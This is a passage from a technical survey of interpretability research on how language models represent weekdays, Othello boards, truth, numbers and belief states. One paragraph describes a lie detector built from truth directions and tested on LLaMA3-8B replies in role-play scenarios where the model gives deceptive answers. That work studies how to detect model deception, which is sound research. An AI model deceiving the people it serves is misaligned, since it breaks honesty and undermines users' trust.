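Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, looked for this rotation in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the model computes an ordinary sum instead. The circle does appear at the word for the starting day or month. But the model combines the starting point with the duration at layer 18, and the circle for the answer does not reliably appear at the end of the prompt until layers 22 to 25. In between, the model represents the sum, so for "six months after August" it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

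The best evidence for this comes from copying the relevant part of the activation into a plain addition prompt. The model then gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, if we count 114 as a match for 14. It never answered with a month. Questions with sums of 9 and 21 led to different numbers, although both answers are September and both sums fall at the same point on a twelve-month circle. The model uses the same few neurons for ordinary addition, where switching off 28 of them in layer 18 cut its accuracy from 95% to 24%.

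These findings are consistent with the intervention experiments. Moving "Monday" to Thursday's position changes the answer whether the later layers use the position as an angle or just look up which number goes with that day. The model seems to store the starting day on the circle, but in Llama-3.1-8B it does not seem to do the arithmetic there. Feucht and colleagues studied only this model and did not work out how it turns 14 into February.

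### Is there anything between Tuesday and Wednesday?

Seven points on a circle could be seven separate features that happen to share a plane. Olah raised this problem in his 2024 note for Anthropic and conceded that any multidimensional feature can probably be described as a collection of one-dimensional ones. He thought continuity would favour counting the circle as one feature. If a model represented "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence of a single feature that can vary smoothly.

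Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and projected the layer 30 activations onto the plane defined by the day names alone. The activations for "very early" lay towards Sunday and those for "very late" towards Tuesday. Phrases with "morning" and "evening" gave similar results. The evidence was only visual, though, and they did not compare these phrases with ones unrelated to time.

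Steering provides a second argument for continuity. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved an activation along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's most probable answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they moved it in a straight line, which cuts across the inside of the circle, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. Distances along the curve also correlated more strongly with differences in the model's output (0.99) than straight-line distances did (0.89).

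Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, dispute both arguments. They first reproduced the effect of clock time on the weekday plane, using prompts that combined 22 times with the seven days. Early times moved the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next, but by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Almost all of the variation with clock time (99.8%) lay outside the weekday plane.

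They also tested whether the small shift affects the model's predictions. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they pushed the activation vector for "Wednesday" up to halfway towards a neighbouring day and measured the hour the model predicted next. The prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. It changed by between one and two hours when they applied a push of the same size off the ring, in the direction that separates late from early. Llama therefore keeps the time of day in the weekday's activation vector, but not as a position between two days.

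Gupta and colleagues found that how smoothly steering works depends on the layer. At layer 28 only a few layers remain, so a smooth change in the activation turns almost directly into a smooth change in the output. When they steered at layer 2, the output stayed nearly constant around each day and changed quickly between days. A small step along the ring had 3.7 times as much effect between days as at a day in Llama, 6.7 times as much in Mistral, and only 1.3 times as much in GPT-2 XL.

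They read this as a sign of seven discrete states, because earlier research suggests that activations from real text lie where small changes have little effect. They admit that nobody knows how reliable this sign is, and that the scores for the weekday words explain part of the pattern. The clock-time experiments are stronger evidence than the sensitivity map because they have controls and test a definite prediction.

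Their search covered only activations for the seven day names, so it could not have found the "weekend" that Engels and colleagues saw between Saturday and Sunday, or the "winter" between December and January. These words may simply be blends of their neighbours, but they are better candidates than the time of day for something between the points.

### The circle under the four tests

**Span.** Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why calendar circles also weave out of their plane. How often two months appear near each other in text depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. The authors prove that word embeddings trained on such statistics consist of pairs of cosines and sines. The first pair goes around once a year, which gives the circle, the second goes around twice, and so on. If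 co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, as it roughly does for calendar words, the variance of the *n*-th pair is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1 + \pi^2 n^2 \sigma^2}$$

where σ sets how slowly it falls off. The second pair therefore always has at least a quarter of the variance of the first.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, found both circles in month embeddings based on Wikipedia text. Neighbouring months were typically 31 degrees apart on the first circle and 66 degrees apart on the second, close to the 30 and 60 degrees that even spacing would give. The first three dimensions look like a circle whose rim rises and falls twice, similar to the edge of a Pringle crisp.

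In the autoencoder clusters, the circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components, because the first measured the feature's intensity. Engels and colleagues suggest thinking of the overall shape as a cone, with the radius of the circle growing along its axis. Representing the weekday therefore takes at least two dimensions, and intensity adds another.

Gupta and colleagues ran the most direct test of additive composition, although for another purpose. They took 32,799 web page excerpts that ended in a weekday and replaced that day with each of the other six. In the weekday plane, the activations for any one day were widely scattered, with a typical spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius. Subtracting each excerpt's average over the seven days reduced the spread to 0.23. Variance is proportional to the square of the spread, so a shift common to all seven days accounts for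 roughly seven-eighths of the variance, as additive composition predicts. The rest may not all be noise, because some contexts also made the ring larger or smaller.

At the end of the arithmetic prompts, Engels and colleagues found a circle in the part of the activation that the starting day and the duration do not separately explain. When features appear not to add, the usual defence is to count their combination as a feature in its own right. That defence is good here because the circle follows the answer, which the model has to represent somehow in order to give it.

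The cone is what Olah's condition on scaling requires, but it is weak evidence by itself because an autoencoder rebuilds activations by adding vectors with non-negative strengths, which favours cones. The sweep over angles and distances is also incomplete because it recorded only the model's top answer, not its confidence.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta and colleagues tested uncertainty about the day with prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying how strongly each prompt favoured one day. As the two days became equally likely, the activation moved towards the centre, by 21 to 27% on average, while its angle from the nearest day hardly changed. An equal blend of two days would also lie nearer the centre, but it would point midway between them. For days two or three apart, the activations instead formed two clusters, one along each day's ray. At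 least at layer 28 of Llama, the activation's direction represents the day, and its distance from the centre represents something like confidence in that day.

A linear probe recovers the cosine and sine of the day's angle, and the intervention shows that the later layers respond to those two numbers. In Llama, a decoder can identify the day at the weekday's own position with nearly perfect accuracy from the earliest layers. Recovering the angle itself still requires a nonlinear step, as the calculation for the simplified week showed.

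### One feature or seven

If the day of the week is a feature, this evidence contradicts the claim that every feature lies along a single direction, and it fits the generalised hypothesis well. But the days could instead be seven one-dimensional features that share a plane, much as five features did in the pentagon of *Toy Models of Superposition*. The seven separate spokes support this reading, as does the earlier result that compressing correlated one-dimensional features can produce an ordered circle.

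Treating the days as seven features puts each one on a line, but the one-dimensional superposition hypothesis, as Engels and colleagues state it, also requires the features' directions to be nearly orthogonal so that the features stay distinct. On an evenly spaced circle, the directions for Monday and Tuesday have a dot product of 0.62, so they don't meet this requirement.

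## Othello boards and true statements, where a better variable restores linearity

The disagreement over weekdays is partly about what to count as a feature. In a model trained on the board game Othello, that choice determined whether the representation looked linear. The first study of the model reported a nonlinear code for the board. Within a year, other researchers had decoded the board with linear probes by slightly changing what the probes predicted about each square.

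### A model that has only seen moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc flips any straight line of opposing discs trapped between it and another disc of its own colour, so a filled square can change colour many times.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model has eight layers and 512-dimensional activation vectors. Its input is a list of moves, with one arbitrary symbol for each of the 60 squares that are empty at the start. The model was given no description of the rules, the grid or the two colours, and was trained only to predict the next move. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because a copy trained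 without games that open at C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of 0.02%.

Li and colleagues trained probes to label each square black, white or empty, to test whether Othello-GPT keeps track of the board. Linear probes mislabelled at least 20.4% of squares at every layer. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. On a network with random weights, the nonlinear probes were hardly better than the linear ones, so their advantage depended on something Othello-GPT had learned.

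Li and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the board state that the nonlinear probe decodes from its activations. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's label for one square changed, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 without the edits. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach. They concluded that the representation appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

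### Mine and theirs

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained model but relabeled each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). The table gives the accuracy of their probes at the worst and best layers.

| Probe | Labels | Worst layer | Best layer |
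|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, theirs, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

A separate study, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), obtained almost the same range for "mine" and "theirs", from 90.8% to 99.5%.

The 75% for colour is about what a probe would score if it recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random, because about half of the squares are empty over a whole game. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares linear probes with a baseline that uses nothing from inside the model. The baseline predicts each square from facts such as who placed the disc there and how long ago, but ignores all flips. It got 80% of squares right, while Garg's own linear probe for colour got 74.5%. For "mine" and "theirs", the baseline scored 81% and the linear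 probe 98.6%, so the model must represent the effect of the flips, and a weighted sum can recover it.

### Colour is a product

Let *o* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. If we write black as +1 and white as −1, the colour of the disc is

$$c = o \times t$$

| Player to move | *t* | Owner of disc | *o* | Colour | *c* = *ot* |
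|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +1 | Mine | +1 | Black | +1 |
| Black | +1 | Theirs | −1 | White | −1 |
| White | −1 | Mine | +1 | White | −1 |
| White | −1 | Theirs | −1 | Black | +1 |

Suppose the network stores *o* and *t* along two directions. A linear probe can then only compute weighted sums of the form

$$g = w_1 o + w_2 t + b$$

The two black rows have scores $w_1 + w_2 + b$ and $-w_1 - w_2 + b$, which average to $b$. The two white rows have scores $-w_1 + w_2 + b$ and $w_1 - w_2 + b$, which also average to $b$. If a threshold separated the colours, one average would be above it and the other below it, which is impossible because they are equal. This pattern is exclusive-or (XOR). The colour depends on whether the two inputs agree, and neither input alone helps predict it.

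A nonlinear probe can compute the product $ot$, because $ot = |o + t| - 1$ for these values and two hidden units are enough to compute an absolute value. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, the blog post that first announced the result, suggested that the earlier nonlinear probe had read two linear features and multiplied them itself.

The explanation is easy to test because colour and ownership differ only by a sign once we fix whose turn it is. Nanda trained a linear probe for colour on only the moves where the same player was next, and its accuracy was nearly perfect. It also worked reasonably well on the other player's moves when he reversed its answers. If a probe is trained on all moves, the sign changes every turn, so the two halves of the training data cancel.

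Othello therefore supports linear readout and is also consistent with the claim that features are one-dimensional. The three labels for a square need two directions, one separating empty from occupied and one separating mine from theirs. The second direction applies only to occupied squares, so the pair fits Engels and colleagues' definition of a mixture and would not count as one irreducible feature.

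*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that a separate probe for each square ignores structure that the squares' directions share. It describes the board with tensor products, which multiply every entry of a vector for the square by every entry of a vector for its state. This code adds the contributions of different squares but multiplies position and state within each square, so changing a square's owner shifts the activation by a vector that depends on the square.

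### True statements and the word "not"

Something similar happened with probes for truth. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on a language model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that the classifier failed on negated statements such as "The city of Bhopal is not in India", and concluded that it had learned something that only correlates with truth. Marks and Tegmark showed that a linear probe generalises if its training data include both affirmative and negated statements, but they left open whether it finds one general direction for truth or several narrow ones.

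Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, answered this with statements on six topics, including the locations of cities, Spanish vocabulary and the classes of animals. They negated every statement by inserting "not", and added versions joined by "and" or "or" and a sample translated into German. For each statement they recorded the activation vector at the last token, in layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B. They then fitted the formula

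$$a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here *μ* is the average for the topic and sentence type, *τ* is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vectors $t_G$ and $t_P$ are the two directions to find.

The product *τp* appears again here, and it indicates whether the city is in the named country, regardless of whether the sentence contains "not". "The city of Bhopal is in India" is true and affirmative, and "The city of Bhopal is not in India" is false and negated, so *τp* is +1 for both.

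The formula explains why the early probes failed. Going from false to true moves the activation by $2(t_G + t_P)$ for affirmative statements and by $2(t_G - t_P)$ for negated ones. A probe that has seen only affirmative statements will point roughly along $t_G + t_P$. Along that direction, the step from false to true for negated statements is proportional to

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2$$

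If the two vectors are equally long, the probe can't separate negated statements at all. If $t_P$ is longer, it gets them backwards.

Bürger and colleagues measured separation with the AUROC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal. The general direction $t_G$ reached 0.98 on affirmative and negated statements together. When they held out one topic at a time, $t_P$ scored close to 1 on the affirmative statements and close to 0 on the negated ones.

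The evidence for exactly two dimensions is weaker. After topic averages were removed and the activations were averaged over statements, the first two principal components explained just over 60% of the variance. Unrelated directions would give only about a sixth for six topics and two sentence types, but almost 40% of the variance remains unexplained. Adding German statements and statements joined by "and" or "or" produced no clear third component. However, after both directions were removed from the activations, a probe trained on cities could still separate true from false statements within that topic. The paper therefore claims only that the truth subspace is at least two-dimensional.

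They also built a lie detector from $t_G$ and a direction for polarity (affirmative or negated). They tested it on 104 replies that LLaMA3-8B gave in role-play scenarios, such as an estate agent asked about termites. The detector classified 93.8% correctly, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 90.5% for a probe based on the difference between the true and false averages. Logistic regression did as well as the detector on simple statements about new topics, so the benefit of separating the directions appeared mainly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

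Later work suggests that the balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative facts were nearly perfect on such facts from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, and they generalised well only in the middle layers. This means $t_P$ would be the longer vector in early layers and $t_G$ in later ones. That pattern would fit a model that computes whether the city and country match before it accounts for "not", though the probes alone can't establish that order.

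The failure also depends on the model, as *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesised. Garg tabulates published results for a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities and tested on their negations. It got 75% right on Llama-2-13B and 37% on Llama-2-70B. The second figure is hard to interpret because the negated set repeats every pair of city and country with the label reversed, and a classifier that was given only the wording and memorised pairs scored 35%. When the training data included negated statements and the test used negated translations, a classifier given only the wording scored 50% and the probes scored 96% and 99%.

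Unlike the plane of the weekday circle, the two-dimensional truth subspace is reducible by the definition of Engels and colleagues. In a balanced set of statements, *τ* and *τp* are statistically independent, so the subspace splits into two one-dimensional features, truth and matching.

The new variable helps less for true statements than it does in Othello, though, where ownership replaced colour, which linear probes can barely find. Truth and polarity fail the addition test, with $D = 4t_P$ over the four combinations. Replacing polarity with matching doesn't fully fix this, because polarity is the product of truth and matching and has a direction of its own. To write the activation as a sum, we need all three variables, even though any two determine the third.

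### Can any failure be redefined away?

In both cases, the failure of a linear probe turned out to be evidence against the researchers' choice of variable rather than against linearity. But if defenders of the linear representation hypothesis can answer every failed probe by proposing another variable, it is hard to see what could refute the hypothesis.

We can always find some variable that a network represents linearly. For example, we could pick a direction at random and call a board "blue" whenever the activation's score along it is above zero. A linear probe would then identify blue boards perfectly, but we would have learned nothing about the network. Nanda and colleagues give a less contrived example, in which a network that computes gravity has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear code for distance or a linear code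 for squared distance, which is the quantity used in Newton's law. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

That seems too pessimistic, because a redefinition can be supported by evidence other than the probe it rescues. The best such evidence comes from interventions. To change a disc's owner, Nanda and colleagues added a fixed vector for "mine" or "theirs" to the activations at each layer. The model's predictions then contained 0.10 errors per case, against 2.72 with no edit. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" vector left 0.02 errors per case. The rules of Othello determine which moves are legal on the altered board, so relabelling the data can't produce this result, and there is no reason to expect it from a push along the "blue" direction.

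Li and colleagues made their edits through a colour probe, and these worked almost as well, so successful editing alone does not favour ownership over colour. But their method had to search for a new change to the activations in each case. With ownership, one vector per square works whichever player is to move, whereas a vector for "black" would have to reverse its sign every turn.

The new variable should also be simple to define, and the task should provide a reason to use it. We can convert colour into ownership for all 64 squares at every layer using only whose turn it is, which leaves little room for fitting the labels to the data. Swapping the colours of all the discs and the player to move leaves the legal moves unchanged, so a network that works with "mine" and "theirs" can use one set of rules where a network that works with colours would need two.

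Nanda got the idea from a neuron that responded to a white disc on D1 and a black one on E2 on odd moves, and to the opposite colours on even moves. Some of the model's attention heads, which copy information between positions, provide further evidence because they attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether the model also stores the board somewhere else. Its probes read the board with 99.4% accuracy at layer 5. New probes, trained after the two original probe directions for each square were removed, reached only 33%, which the paper equates with random guessing. So there seems to be no second linear copy of the board at that layer.

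The hypothesis also led to a prediction that could have failed. According to Nanda, Olah had said in advance that the nonlinear probe was computing something from an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote both Othello papers, expected a truly nonlinear one. This is only one prediction about a small model, but their disagreement shows that the hypothesis isn't compatible with every possible result.

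The evidence for the truth directions is weaker. The general direction carries over to new topics, to German and to lies in conversation, which a variable fitted to one dataset would be unlikely to do. However, Bürger and colleagues did not intervene on the two-dimensional subspace, and list this as future work. The two directions describe the activations well, but may not correspond to how the model works. Testing this would require changing $t_G$ and $t_P$ separately and checking whether the model's answers follow truth in the first case and matching in the second.

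By the same standards, the hypothesis would be in doubt if interventions showed that a network uses some property, but linear probes and fixed vectors failed for that property and for every simple variable the task suggests. Othello-GPT looked like such a case for several months, so researchers need to search thoroughly for alternative variables. Lee and colleagues favour a stricter rule, under which the model, layer, feature and data are fixed before testing. Under that rule, the Othello experiments refuted the hypothesis that the model represents colour linearly and confirmed a separate hypothesis that it represents ownership linearly.

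## Number helices and belief fractals in low-dimensional subspaces

Researchers found that a model's representation of the Othello board was linear once they changed the variable they were looking for. The linear view can be defended in the same way for two shapes that look far less linear: a helix on which language models seem to represent numbers, and a fractal that appears when transformers track probabilities.

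A complicated shape in activation space can arise in two ways. The feature's values may already form a complicated set, which the network reproduces with a linear map, as with the belief fractal. Or the values may be simple and the network encodes them nonlinearly, as with the number helix. Whole numbers lie on a line, and no linear map turns a line into a helix. To get a helix, we first have to compute nonlinear functions of the number, so the case for calling the helix linear depends on how freely we may choose those functions.

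### Nine functions of a number

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examines how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add two numbers between 0 and 99. The models get 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of these 10,000 problems right. In GPT-J's activations for single numbers, the first principal component rose roughly linearly with the number, up to 99. The activations also repeated with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which makes sense for a network that tracks evenness and the last digit.

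To capture both patterns, they modelled the activation for a number *a* as

$$h(a) = C\,B(a)$$

$$B(a) = \left(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right)$$

where *C* is a matrix with one column per function. With a single period this is an ordinary helix, in which *a* gives the height and the cosine and sine go around in a circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark used the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. For 37, the circle of period 10 is then seven-tenths of the way round, and the circle of period 2 is halfway round because 37 is odd. The number 47 has the same position on the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10, and differs only in height and on the circle of period 100.

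Four periods give nine functions, so the shape spans at most nine of the 4,096 dimensions in these models. For whole numbers it spans at most eight, because the sine with period 2 is always zero.

They found *C* by linear regression. To test the fit, they ran GPT-J on a prompt with the wrong first number, replaced the activation at that number with the formula's output for the right one, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. The table gives the rise at the best layer for each method.

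| Task | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial of degree 9 | Nine principal components | Real activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 7.21 | 6.83 | 3.09 | 6.13 | 8.34 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 2.93 | 6.16 | 7.45 |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 4.55 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 5.48 |
| 1.5 × *a* | 5.16 | 4.85 | 4.84 | 6.65 | 7.86 |
| Remainder of *a* ÷ 2 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 2.98 | 4.77 | 6.70 |

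For addition, the helix does better than the first nine principal components, even though those are the nine dimensions with the most variance. The polynomial has as many terms as the helix but does less than half as well, so the periodic functions matter, not just the number of terms. But the helix does worse than the principal components on three of the six tasks, and on division it only ties with the polynomial. Numbers in GPT-J probably have some structure that the helix leaves out.

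Kantamneni and Tegmark also argue that the models add by rotating these circles, like the hands of a clock. They could not isolate the step that would perform the rotation, and the evidence was weaker for Llama. The evidence for the periods themselves is stronger. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B uses features with periods 2, 5 and 10 even to add months, where a period of 12 would seem more natural.

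A straight line would be a simpler way to represent numbers, but it would have to be extremely precise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of numbers with an *R*² of 0.997 (1 is a perfect fit), yet adding along that line gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself.

### A belief state in three numbers

The fractal comes from a different kind of experiment, in which researchers know exactly what the network ought to represent. They generate text with a hidden Markov process, which moves at random between hidden states and emits a letter at each step. An observer sees only the letters, and the observer's belief state is the list of probabilities of each hidden state, given the letters so far.

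One such process, Mess3, has three states and three letters. At each step, the machine stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two, each with probability 0.05, and then emits a letter. State 1 emits A with probability 0.85 and B or C with probability 0.075 each. State 2 mostly emits B and state 3 mostly emits C, with the same probabilities.

Suppose the observer starts with no information and sees an A. The belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Before the next letter the machine may move, which changes the probabilities to about (0.773, 0.114, 0.114). If the next letter is B, the observer multiplies each of these by that state's probability of emitting B, which gives about (0.058, 0.097, 0.009), and divides by the total so that they sum to 1 again. In general, if η is the belief written as a row, *T*⁽ˣ⁾ holds the joint probabilities of moving between each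 pair of states and emitting letter *x*, and **1** is a column of ones, the new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

| Letters seen | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| AA | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| AB | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| BA | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |
| ABB | 0.052 | 0.934 | 0.014 |

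Because the three probabilities sum to 1, every belief is a point in a flat triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each letter maps the whole triangle onto a smaller one inside it, nearer the corner that letter favours. The next letter does the same to the result, so the possible beliefs form a fractal of triangles within triangles at ever smaller scales, whether or not a network encodes them.

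### Recovering the fractal from activations

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer to predict the next letter of Mess3. They never showed it the hidden states. They then used linear regression to find a map

$$b \approx W h + c$$

from the 64 numbers in the final layer's activation vector *h* to the ideal observer's belief *b*. The predicted beliefs reproduced the fractal in fine detail.

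A regression with 64 inputs might produce a desired shape by chance, so a control experiment shuffled which belief was paired with which text. The target was still the fractal, but it was no longer linked to the text, and the regression sent every point to the centre of the triangle. A map fitted on 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) found a second fractal at an intermediate stage of processing. This one does not match the ideal beliefs, so fractal structure alone does not show that a network has computed the right probabilities.

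A linear probe on Mess3 can't distinguish a network that represents the hidden states from one that represents only the next letter's probabilities, because the two are linearly related. The probability that the next letter is A, for example, is about 0.114 + 0.659η₁, where η₁ is the belief in state 1, and the same holds for the other letters and states. Shai and colleagues also used a process that emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if they differ. It has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same next-bit probabilities. Distances between the network's representations followed distances between beliefs (*R*² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-bit predictions (*R*² = 0.31). But no single layer represented these beliefs linearly, and the regression worked only on the activations of all layers joined together, which also gives it more inputs to fit with.

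The linearity is an empirical finding, because the task does not require it. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the random-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

They did not test whether the network uses the beliefs. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, using six open language models that were not trained on such data. They prompted each model with sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak *R*² between 0.83 and 0.99. Changing the activations at the last ten positions to encode a different belief shifted the models' predictions to match it. Encoding a random belief did not produce the target prediction.

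The high *R*² values call for caution because, for several processes, probes scored surprisingly well even on activations from sequences of independent random letters. Balcells and colleagues warn that linear regression can find structure that the activations do not encode, particularly when the target has few dimensions. The interventions are better evidence, but changing the belief also changes the next-letter probabilities, and that change may account for some or all of the effect on predictions.

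The evidence from ordinary text is weaker. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, steered a language model along one of eight unrelated directions at each token as it generated text. The active direction stayed the same or moved to a neighbour on a ring. A small transformer trained on the text represented beliefs about the active direction with an *R*² of 0.49. A control trained on text where the direction jumped at random reached 0.41 on the same documents, so only the difference can be attributed to learning the ring. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents without planting a latent variable. It found 13 candidates but calls the findings preliminary, because dictionary vectors can span such a shape even if positions inside it predict nothing.

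### Both shapes under the four tests

Beliefs over three states vary in two dimensions, but the regression by Shai and colleagues does not show that the activations do too. It predicts beliefs from activations, so the activations could also vary in directions that do not affect the prediction. If a network's output scores are logarithms of probabilities, its final layer should hold more than a flat copy of the triangle of beliefs, because taking logarithms curves the triangle. Consistent with this, Balcells and colleagues found that linear probes can recover the logarithms too. The helix regression predicts activations from functions of the number, so it does model the activations themselves. The lower scores on some tasks suggest that eight dimensions are not quite enough.

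Neither shape lies along one direction, but the fractal is a weak objection to the one-dimensional claim. A defender can treat the probability of each state as a separate feature. The belief part of the activation is then the sum

$$\eta_1 v_1 + \eta_2 v_2 + \eta_3 v_3$$

with one direction per state. If the triangle is equilateral, these directions are 120 degrees apart when we measure them from its centre, so they are not nearly orthogonal, as the version that Engels and colleagues tested requires. The same defence is less natural for the helix, where it would make the cosine of a number's last digit a feature in its own right.

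There is good evidence that neural networks represent beliefs about separate things by adding a representation of each. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent three-state processes in parallel and combined their outputs into single tokens. A joint code, with a probability for each of the 243 combinations of states, varies in 242 dimensions, while a code that adds five separate beliefs needs only ten. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance, whereas the joint code would have needed 135. Larger networks with room for the joint code gave similar results.

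Another analysis came close to testing additive composition directly. It varied one process at a time and combined the results over many settings of the other four. The five processes needed 14 dimensions in total, or about three each. In the joint code, the shift caused by one process depends on the beliefs about the others, and these shifts could fill up to 162 dimensions.

When the authors replaced some tokens with random ones, beliefs about the five processes became correlated, so a sum of separate beliefs lost information. The networks still settled on about ten dimensions first, and expanded later when there was a lot of noise. Additive composition seems to be the easier solution for a transformer to learn, but not one that it keeps at any cost. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports separable linear representations for two interacting agents as well, and proves that the joint belief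 about them stays a simple product if it starts as one. (Beliefs about the mean and spread of a list of numbers are a harder case.)

For numbers, additive composition depends on what we count as a feature. Kantamneni and Tegmark model the activation at the equals sign as helix(*a*) + helix(*b*) + helix(*a* + *b*). The last term breaks the addition test for *a* and *b*. On the circle of period 10, for example, switching both numbers between 0 and 5 gives

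$$D = \cos 0 - \cos\pi - \cos\pi + \cos 2\pi = 4$$

along the cosine direction, instead of zero. As with the answers to weekday questions, addition holds again if we count the sum as a feature of its own.

The helix does worst on scaling. Doubling the vector for 20 gives the height for 40, but it also doubles the radius of each circle, and no number lies on the larger circles. The formula has no separate term for strength. Beliefs do somewhat better. Halving the distance between (0.85, 0.075, 0.075) and the centre of the triangle gives about (0.59, 0.20, 0.20), which is a weaker belief in the same state. But doubling the original distance gives a probability above 1, so the scaling works only inside the triangle.

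A weighted sum can read a belief directly. It can also read a number's size from the linear part of the helix, and whether it is even from the circle of period 2. The last digit takes several weighted sums, one per digit. Seeing a periodic pattern is not enough to conclude that such readouts work, as Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, prove with codes like

$$e(n) = \text{last digit} + B \times \text{tens digit}$$

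The strength of the period-10 pattern in this code does not depend on *B*. But when *B* = 1, the numbers 19 and 91 have the same activation, so no probe can recover the last digit. Fu and colleagues found something similar when they trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, on the same text. The LSTM had the stronger period-10 pattern, but linear probes for the last digit did no better than chance on it. On the transformer, the probes scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

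Fu and colleagues write that numbers "are not linearly encoded", although they report that linear probes recover remainders almost perfectly in models with up to 671 billion parameters. Kantamneni and Tegmark similarly call the helix a "nonlinear feature manifold". Both descriptions are right if they mean that the activation is not a linear function of the number, but the activation could still be a sum of features in low-dimensional subspaces.

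### How many functions are too many?

As with the "blue" Othello boards, a free choice of functions can make any code linear. Take one function for each number from 0 to 99, equal to 1 for that number and 0 for all others. A matrix with 100 columns then reproduces any 100 activation vectors exactly, and calling the result "linear in known functions of the number" says nothing about the network. The belief fractal mostly avoids this problem, because the process fixes the probabilities before training starts. (Many hidden Markov processes can generate the same text, but Shai and colleagues argue that the smallest one gives a natural choice.)

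For *N* values, *N* − 1 functions and a constant can fit anything. If we assign the values to the activations in random order, *k* independent functions explain on average a share of

$$\frac{k}{N-1}$$

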